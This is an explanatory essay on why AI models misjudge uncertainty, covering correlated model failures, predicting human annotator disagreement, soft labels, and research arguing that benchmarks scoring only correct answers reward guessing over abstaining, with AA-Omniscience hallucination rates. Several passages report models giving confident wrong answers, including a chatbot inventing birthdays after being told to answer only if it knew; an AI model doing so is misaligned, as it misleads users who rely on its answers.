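Buying a second model from another company restores only part of this signal. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed 11 of them. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. On average, two systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. Cases on which models tend to fail probably exaggerate the overlap, but they are also the cases where a hospital would most want a second opinion.

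Different models do sometimes disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), language models labelled chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of them. It cites earlier studies that found more disagreement among people on such tasks. Having several AI agents discuss a case is an even weaker check, because a later agent may only repeat the first one's reading. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians to count an agent's agreement only if the agent has gone back to the source material and added something, such as new evidence or a missing fact. It also advises treating unresolved contradictions between agents as a sign of uncertainty.

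### Asking a model how people would split

A language model might be able to estimate human disagreement even if it shows none of its own. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets in which several people had labelled every item. One covered hate speech, another preferences between chatbot answers, and the other three positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts.

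The researchers compared three kinds of model: ordinary assistants that answered directly, the same assistants told to reason step by step first, and reasoning models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and smaller models trained on its output. Each kind came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model with and without five worked examples in the prompt. To get the predicted split, they either asked for a percentage or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. This made 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings.

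Two measures compared the predictions with the human labels. Let $p_d$ be the share of people who answered "yes" on item $d$, and $\hat{p}_d$ the model's prediction. The first measure, VarCorr, is the correlation across items between the human variance and the predicted variance:

$$\mathrm{VarCorr} = \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(p_d(1-p_d),\; \hat{p}_d(1-\hat{p}_d)\bigr)$$

The variance is largest when people split evenly, so a high correlation means that the model picks out the disputed items. The second measure, DistAlign, is the average gap between the two shares, so lower is better:

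$$\mathrm{DistAlign} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |p_d - \hat{p}_d|$$

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 80% of clerks would pay a claim and the model predicts 20%, both variances are 0.16, but the probabilities differ by 0.6.

From each dataset, Ni and colleagues picked 200 highly disputed items, on which at least two people had dissented and the minority gave between a third and a half of the labels. On these items, the reasoning models had a smaller gap than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models did better in 40% of comparisons on VarCorr and 62% on DistAlign. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped.

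Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because ordinary assistants did better on the disputed items in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned first. The averages are also less unfavorable to the reasoning models than the 18% is. In prompts without worked examples, the reasoning models had a smaller average gap on four of the five datasets than ordinary assistants that answered directly. For the disputed chatbot preferences, for example, the average gap was 0.272 for direct answers, 0.240 for reasoning models and 0.202 for ordinary assistants that reasoned first. With worked examples, the reasoning models did worse than direct answers on four of the five datasets. The clearest finding is therefore that reasoning models do worse than ordinary assistants that reason first.

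Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on problems with a single right answer. A later section explains how such training concentrates probability. They also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning model's assumption would be wrong at an insurer whose two offices read the same policy differently.

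How the model was asked mattered even more than the type of model. On disputed items, asking for a percentage beat counting repeated answers in 98.3% of comparisons. Counting was better at predicting the majority label, so a method chosen for finding that label may poorly predict how many people would reject it.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how much workers disagree. Suppose 60% of clerks would pay a claim and the insurer scores "pay" as correct. A model that answers "pay" with 100% confidence has no calibration error on this claim, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who would refuse.

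Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a more favourable effect of reasoning. They tested seven reasoning models on three sets of language questions, each answered by 100 people, and measured the probabilities the models gave each answer before and after reasoning. The probabilities moved closer to the split among the human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes even when accuracy fell. They then had models continue from one another's reasoning. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in closeness to the human split, which depended mostly on the model reading the text. The reasoning determined which answer ranked first but had little effect on how the remaining probability was spread. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey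 of this field, calls the evidence on reasoning mixed. The findings may differ partly because Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself, while Ni and colleagues compared it with a different model.

Training on human labels often helped more than using a larger model. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models on thousands of items with several labels each. On disputed chatbot preferences, the better small model had an average gap of 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large model. On disputed hate speech, the large models did better, with a gap of 0.170 compared with 0.246 for the small models.

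### Soft labels

Repeated decisions can also go directly into training as a soft label, which keeps the spread of human judgements. The kitchen leak would be labelled 60% "pay" and 40% "refuse" instead of just "pay". Log loss on that one claim is then lowest at a probability of 0.6, which the model in the previous section could learn only from thousands of identical-looking claims. Memorisation also does less harm, because a network that memorises the soft label gives the leak a probability of 0.6 instead of the near 1 it would learn from a majority label.

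In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on images of digits. Some were handwritten, and others came from software that blends two digits into one ambiguous shape. They recruited 480 people, and about six of them labelled each image by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. In one version of the soft labels, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes", so someone who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributed 67% to 4 and 33% to 9. The soft label was the average of these contributions across the people who labelled the image.

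Earlier studies had compared soft labels with a dataset's original labels, some of which were wrong, so part of the improvement may have come from correcting mistakes. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both kinds of label, soft and majority, from the same new answers. They then trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on each kind. Soft labels lowered its confidence mainly where people had disagreed. Late in training, its average confidence on blended images that had divided people was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.61 with soft labels. On images that everyone had labelled the same way, the averages were 0.92 and 0.89.

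Although the network's confidence fell, its accuracy on disputed blended images it had not seen in training rose from 60.7% to 65.1%. Its probabilities also moved closer to the human split, with extra log loss falling from 0.91 to 0.48. Labels from another model were a poor substitute for human ones. The blended images came with model-generated labels, which differed from the human majority on about a third of the images. A network trained on those labels had an average confidence of 0.82 on the disputed images.

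The experiments used digits and small networks, which the researchers chose partly to limit memorisation. They warn against assuming similar results for medical images or language. A large model trained on insurance files might gain more from soft labels because it can memorise more. It might also gain less, because clerks disagree for more complicated reasons than unclear handwriting. Collecting six decisions per claim would take about six times as much work as collecting one, but some earlier research used 50 labels per image.

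### What "probably" means

A cheaper option would be to ask one clerk for a decision and a degree of certainty. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shows a difficulty with this in image models that first predict features, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to predict the species. A person can correct a feature, and the model recalculates the species. Models trained only on feature labels that expressed no doubt gained much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

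In an existing set of bird photographs, people had marked each feature as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to decide what probability "probably" stood for, and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The marks also didn't show which alternatives people had in mind. Someone who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may be deciding between two shapes or may have no idea. A "not sure" box on a claims form would also leave the probability unclear, because one clerk might tick it when 90% sure and another only when 55% sure.

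Collins and colleagues therefore had 89 people set a probability for every plausible value of each feature, which gave 4,984 detailed labels. Most people seemed reasonably well calibrated, although the many correct zeros for rare colours inflated their scores. A few were very badly calibrated. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. The models still handled these richer labels poorly. According to *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about the study, human involvement lowered the overall performance of the combined systems. The researchers argue that forcing people to sound certain may be worse, for instance when a bird's tail is hidden from view, but they don't present this as a measured result.

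The later digit study used a simpler form, partly because people are poor at giving numerical probabilities. Workers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit, which shows which digits they were considering but not how likely they thought each one was. People's thresholds for "unsure" still differ, and averaging the answers hides those differences.

### Predicting disagreement directly

If the insurer only needs to know which claims deserve a second opinion, it can train a model to predict disagreement itself. Raghu and colleagues did this with the eye photographs. For a photograph that received grade $l$ from a share $p_l$ of its doctors, the chance that two grades drawn at random differ is

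$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

One model learned to predict directly whether this figure was high or low. Another learned to predict the grades, and the researchers calculated the disagreement indirectly from its probabilities. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen disputed photograph above an undisputed one. The direct method scored 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for the basic indirect method and 76.6% for an improved version. On a separate set of photographs, the researchers ranked cases by how far individual doctors' grades were from a consensus grade. The direct models ranked them about as well as five doctors' grades would, and the indirect models about as well as four doctors' grades.

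The direct method has an advantage because doctors often know things, such as a patient's history, that the photograph doesn't show. For a decision between "pay" and "refuse", the disagreement formula becomes $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a clerk would pay. A classifier that can't see everything the clerks see learns only the average of $p$ over claims that look alike to it. By the first section's formula for splitting uncertainty, disagreement calculated from that average is too high by twice the variance of $p$ among those claims. Raghu and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

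The two offices from the previous section show that the direct method can learn the correct disagreement rate, but that its result depends on which clerks are paired. Without postcodes, a classifier gives every leak claim a probability of 0.6, which implies that two clerks would disagree on 48% of them. Two clerks in the same office would disagree on only about 5%. A direct model trained on same-office pairs would learn the correct 5%, and the insurer would conclude that the claims were easy. If each pair instead had one clerk from the north and one from the south, they would disagree on 95%, and the model would flag nearly every claim. The method also needs many cases with at least two decisions, which the insurer's archive lacks.

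Disagreement may be much harder to predict for text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Predictions from simple features such as length scored 58% on the measure Raghu and colleagues used. Predictions from a numerical summary of the full text scored 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Nearly all the cases had only two judgements, so the data reveal little about how disputed each case really was.

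Borgohain and Mariathas did find one cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians who recognise that a medical question is open can still agree on what a good answer looks like. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but missing context is something a claims clerk could note on a file.

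Disagreement can also help in testing a model. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) builds on the work of Raghu and colleagues by using the amount of disagreement about each case to weight a classifier's errors. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can then score differently, depending on which cases they got wrong.

### How reliable the clerks are

Real clerks might be less aware of how much their judgements differ than the insurer's clerks described so far. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports on research by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein into inconsistent professional judgement. The researchers asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and the median answer was 10%. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43%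 between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. If the adjusters underestimated the variation as much as the executives did, few could have reported that a colleague would decide a claim differently.

People also contradict themselves. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with each other 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning*, studied choices between risky options and found that the best models predicted people's choices better than those people's own earlier answers to the same problems did.

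In *Toward More Consistent Decision-Making*, Ng treats consistency as one of the main advantages of automation, because similar people then get similar decisions. Ng describes a project that measured how much one doctor's diagnoses changed between morning and afternoon. A trained network such as the insurer's classifier always gives the same output for the same input, unlike a language model that picks its tokens at random. This consistency helps customers, because the outcome of a claim no longer depends on who opens the file or when.

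But inconsistency can be informative too. Ng says that the doctor was brilliant and that the score mostly measured how ambiguous the task was. The changing diagnoses therefore showed which cases were difficult, and that information is lost when a classifier repeats the same answer. The insurer can make consistent decisions and still keep this information by occasionally having two clerks decide the same claim and storing both answers.

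Clerks are not clearly better than models at judging their own certainty, so a clerk's "80% sure" may deserve no more trust than a model's. Rastogi and colleagues note that people find it hard to calibrate their confidence, use different scales for it and tend to give a decision without saying how sure they are. People's explanations of a decision may also not match how they reached it.

### What a clerk's report adds

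The most useful part of a clerk's report is often the reason for the doubt. Two of the five clerks leaned only slightly towards paying for the kitchen leak, at 60% and 55%. One was missing the plumber's report, and the other could not interpret the clause on gradual damage. A classifier's 0.6 would not show whether the claim needed a call to the plumber or a ruling from head office. Even if a clerk judges probabilities poorly, the reason is still useful, and someone else can check it, for instance by looking for the plumber's report in the file.

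To use this information, the insurer would have to record it when the clerk makes the decision, since few people could recall their doubts about a claim from ten years ago. Clerks could fill in a short form with the clause in question, any missing documents and the name of anyone consulted. A model trained on these forms could learn to predict which new claims would raise a similar query, much as Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict disagreement. HealthBench's results suggest that such predictions might be weak for written files. Once the model has replaced the clerks, nobody would record queries about a newly ambiguous clause or a new kind of pipe unless some claims still went to a person.

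## Why models guess at what they do not know

A clerk who can't find the start date of a customer's policy can write "ask underwriting" on the file, but a language model asked for the date will often give one anyway. The contradictory and incomplete records discussed in the last two sections explain some false answers, but a model trained on error-free text can also give false answers. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved this for calibrated base models in a 2025 preprint. *Nature* published their revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

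The proof covers only pretraining. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it often doesn't. The four researchers blame the usual tests, which give more points for guessing than for abstaining.

### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones can't reliably write correct ones either. They prove this by using a language model as a classifier of statements and showing that its error rate when classifying sets a minimum for its error rate when writing statements.

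Suppose a finite set of plausible statements consists of valid statements $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The base model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$, which is the chance that a statement it generates is false. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors.

The classifier takes a test in which half the examples are statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from $\mathcal{E}$. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the classifier's error rate on this test. Then

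$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $A$ is the set of statements that the classifier accepts, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between how often the model generates statements in $A$ and how often they occur in the training text.

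The two halves of the test count equally, so twice the classifier's error rate is the chance that it rejects a random training statement plus the chance that it accepts a random error. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the test picks each error with probability $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The chance of accepting a random error is therefore at most the total probability that the model gives to errors inside $A$.

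The chance of rejecting a training statement is $1 - p(A)$. This is at most $\delta$ more than the chance that the model generates something outside $A$. What it generates there is either an error or a valid statement, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The errors inside and outside $A$ add up to $\mathrm{err}$, so

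$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;\le\; \mathrm{err} + \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} + \delta$$

which is the same bound rearranged.

One person's birthday shows how close the bound can be to the model's actual error rate. Of 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. If the model has learned nothing about this person, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, so it is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid statements, and its error rate is 0.5. Since $A$ is empty, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

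Any system that fits the distribution of a text has the same problem with statements it can't classify, however it works inside and whether or not it writes one token at a time.

### Birthdays that appear once

Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text. Many other people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's never appear. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala showed that the share of facts appearing exactly once predicts how often a base model will hallucinate. The new bound extends their result to questions and to "I don't know" as an answer. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

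An estimate that Alan Turing devised for a different purpose can predict how often a model will be asked for a birthday it has never seen. Suppose that 20% of the statements of people's birthdays in the training text are the only one about that person. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't include that person's birthday. If new questions ask about each person as often as the text would suggest, a new question is almost equivalent to the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

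The model can only guess the birthdays of people whose dates weren't in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and the missing dates cannot have affected training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats them in its proof as if someone drew them at random after training, so a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of facts and training examples:

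$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; u - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $u$ is the share of the $N$ training statements that appear once, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in which facts the text included. With a billion statements and $u = 0.20$, the bound is $0.200 - 0.005 - 0.005 = 0.19$ for a calibrated model. With a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. The theorem therefore guarantees something close to the rule of thumb that 20% leads to 20% only when the training text is very large.

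The errors in the proof concern birthdays that the model has never seen. The researchers use the birthdays that appear once in the text only to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. A model can memorise these, and the researchers describe a calibrated method that recalls every fact it has seen and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is also close to 20%, so a calibrated model cannot do much better than that and need not do much worse. Real models make more errors because they also fail to recall some facts they have seen once or twice.

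### Why a base model doesn't abstain

The theory counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a base model could avoid all these errors by giving it whenever a birthday was missing from the training text. But that model would be poorly calibrated, because it would write "I don't know" more often than the training text does. Log loss rewards a model for matching the text's frequency, and people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

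Suppose the text always gives a date. A model that correctly answered the 80% of questions it had seen and abstained on the other 20% would make no errors. But it would write "I don't know" in 20% of cases, a response that never appears in the text. Its miscalibration $\delta$ would then be 0.20, which lowers the bound on errors by the same amount, to zero.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the statements in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to add up to one, the log loss changes at a rate of $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$ as $s$ moves away from 1. This rate is $\delta$ apart from its sign. If $\delta$ weren't zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would reduce the loss, and training would move the model in that direction. A small $\delta$ requires calibration only at a single cut-off, which is a much weaker condition than an expected calibration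 error of zero. Even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would satisfy it. Measurements of base models support the assumption that $\delta$ is small. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its post-training.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a simple program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it also fails to imitate ordinary text. OpenAI likewise says that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those questions.

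According to other theorists' results, which Kalai and colleagues cite, for many kinds of language a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database program is an extreme case of the second failure. An assistant for customers needs a balance between the two failures, since one that abstained on every question outside its database would be safe but of little use.

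Real text contains errors and can word a fact in several ways, and allowing for this would raise the error rate. Dropping the assumption that facts are random would lower it. Birthdays are close to random, but the insurer's reporting deadlines are not. If six policies in ten allow 30 days, a model that has never seen a particular policy can guess "30 days" and be right 60% of the time. Customers may ask about rare policies more often than the training text mentions them, in which case the share of facts seen once would underestimate the errors.

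### Errors that a better model can avoid

A model can fail at judging statements because it lacks facts, but also because it is too simple for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Consider the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two openings are equally common, at least half of the model's completions will be wrong, however much text it was trained on.

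Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it never gets the separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word first and counts reliably, though reasoning could not help a model work out a stranger's birthday.

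Some problems are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, and some questions resemble familiar ones but have a different answer. "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" can mislead a model that has mostly seen questions about which of two materials is denser. A model could avoid all these errors by abstaining, but whether it learns to do so depends on its post-training, and so partly on what its developers want it to score well on.

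### A wrong answer costs nothing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $c$ of being right, giving that answer scores $c$ points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

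Suppose the insurer compares two assistants on 100 questions about its policies. Both answer the same 60 correctly. On the other 40, assistant A says "I don't know", while assistant B guesses and gets 10 right. B scores 70 and A scores 60, so an insurer that looks only at the score will buy B. Its customers will then get 30 wrong answers for every 70 right ones, whereas A would have given them no wrong answers.

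Some school examinations deal with this by taking marks away for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams do so, and the American SAT did in earlier years. For a model that should answer only when its chance of being right is above some level $t$, the right penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right now has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model does better by abstaining. An answer with an 80% chance is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$.

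The expected score for answering depends on both numbers, while abstaining always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A one-point penalty for each wrong answer is enough to reverse the insurer's ranking. Assistant A still scores 60, and B scores $70 - 30 = 40$. With a three-point penalty, B scores −20, less than it would get for leaving the whole test blank.

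### What the main tests reward

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models. Eight came from two popular leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, mathematics competitions and programming tasks.

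The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, abstaining may score lower than guessing. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Language models that grade long answers also sometimes accept wrong ones.

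Humanity's Last Exam also collects a confidence figure with each answer and reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave 0% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible error if they were all right.

The ten tests were a small sample and left out some that reward caution. For instance, the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes questions about a bombing where two people of different religions ran from the scene. The correct answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell, but these questions did not count towards the leaderboard's headline ranking.

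More recent rankings have partly changed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests into a widely followed index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5% of the index depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Most of the rest measures success at tasks. In one of the nine tests, where AI agents do several weeks' worth of office projects, an agent can abandon a task but is warned not to do so "to escape difficulty". The warning is reasonable, because an agent that gives up too soon is useless, but it also encourages the agent to submit work it is unsure about.

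### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their penalties in the instructions. A question could end by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing. This is called open-rubric evaluation because the model can see the scoring rule. They would also add the penalties to established tests such as SWE-bench, because developers could skip a separate test of hallucination.

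If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, no model can be best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. When the hidden penalty is three points, a model that answers at 60% confidence scores lower than one that waits until 80%, but when it is one point, the order may reverse. If the instructions state the penalty and the confidence level it implies, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above that level and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by changing the stated level and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without asking the model for a percentage.

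*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code for the *Nature* version, describes a test of behavioural calibration. The test gives four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, varies the instructions about abstaining, and grades all the answers in the same way. A behaviourally calibrated model should abstain more as the instructions become stricter, and the answers it withholds should mostly be wrong.

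Telling a model not to guess may not be enough unless it has also been trained not to. The chatbot in the first section gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though the user had told it to answer only if it knew. That was a single question to a 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3, but it suggests that models can keep guessing even when users ask them not to.

### Objections to the scoring account

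Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a good test of hallucination is not enough if the existing tests stay the same, because an extra test works only for faults that can be fixed without affecting other scores. If a model starts too many answers with "Certainly", one extra test can fix this, because the opening word doesn't affect its mathematics scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers. If nine tests penalize abstaining and one rewards it, a developer has a reason to accept a poor score on the one that rewards it.

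Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess either. A model that looks up the insurer's policy documents will have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as declining to answer.

A harder problem is that the model needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. The formula gives the best choice for a given $c$ but doesn't help the model estimate $c$. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, it will answer these questions because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.2 points on each ($0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$). Penalties might still push developers to improve the estimates. A later section covers how well models can detect their own ignorance.

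Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. "Sometime in autumn" may be a useful answer about a birthday, and asking which policy a customer means may be better than either answering or abstaining. Small chances of error also add up in long answers. If a letter from the insurer contains 20 independent facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, the letter has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. If one falsehood makes the whole letter count as wrong, the model should not send it at $t = 0.75$, although a customer might much prefer it to no letter, particularly if the likely mistakes are minor.

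The choice of $t$ is partly arbitrary too. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but a wrong deadline harms a customer more than a wrong date harms a pub quiz player, and no general test can cover every use. Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary level is still fair if the instructions state it. That settles how to compare models in a test, but not how they should answer ordinary users, who rarely mention a penalty. A model could therefore follow stated levels perfectly and still guess in conversation.

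### Measuring abstention

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers, makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' index. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

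Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. The answer "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in the four categories, the test's overall score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

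Jackson and colleagues call this the Omniscience Index, which is called the net score in the current version of the test. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. A model scores zero if it abstains on every question or if it gets half of them right and half wrong.

The hallucination rate is a separate figure, the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

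$$\frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

A hallucination rate of 80% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 80% of the time, and abstains or gives a partial answer in the remaining cases. The rate is not, as its name might suggest, the share of all the model's answers that are false.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to $0.81 \times 61 \approx 49$ questions in every 100 and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16%. But its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave only 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and scored about −6, ahead of GPT-5.

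### Current models

Version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones. As a result, most models score lower than on the previous version, and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the questions are public, but models do about equally well on public and private ones, which suggests that they haven't simply memorised the answers.

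On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gave $79 - 67 = 12$ wrong answers per 100 questions. The remaining 9 were abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.2 therefore gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). It knows a remarkable amount by the standards of 2025, but when it lacks an answer it still guesses more often than not, despite an instruction to abstain.

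Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, behave very differently, with hallucination rates of 4%. Even if they knew nothing, they would give no more than about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. But they are less accurate than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 take the top three places by net score, the third with 64 points. At a hallucination rate of 4%, a Gemini model with an accuracy above about 65% would have ranked ahead of that third version. The two Gemini models therefore leave at least a third of the questions without a full and correct answer, nearly always because they abstain or answer only in part.

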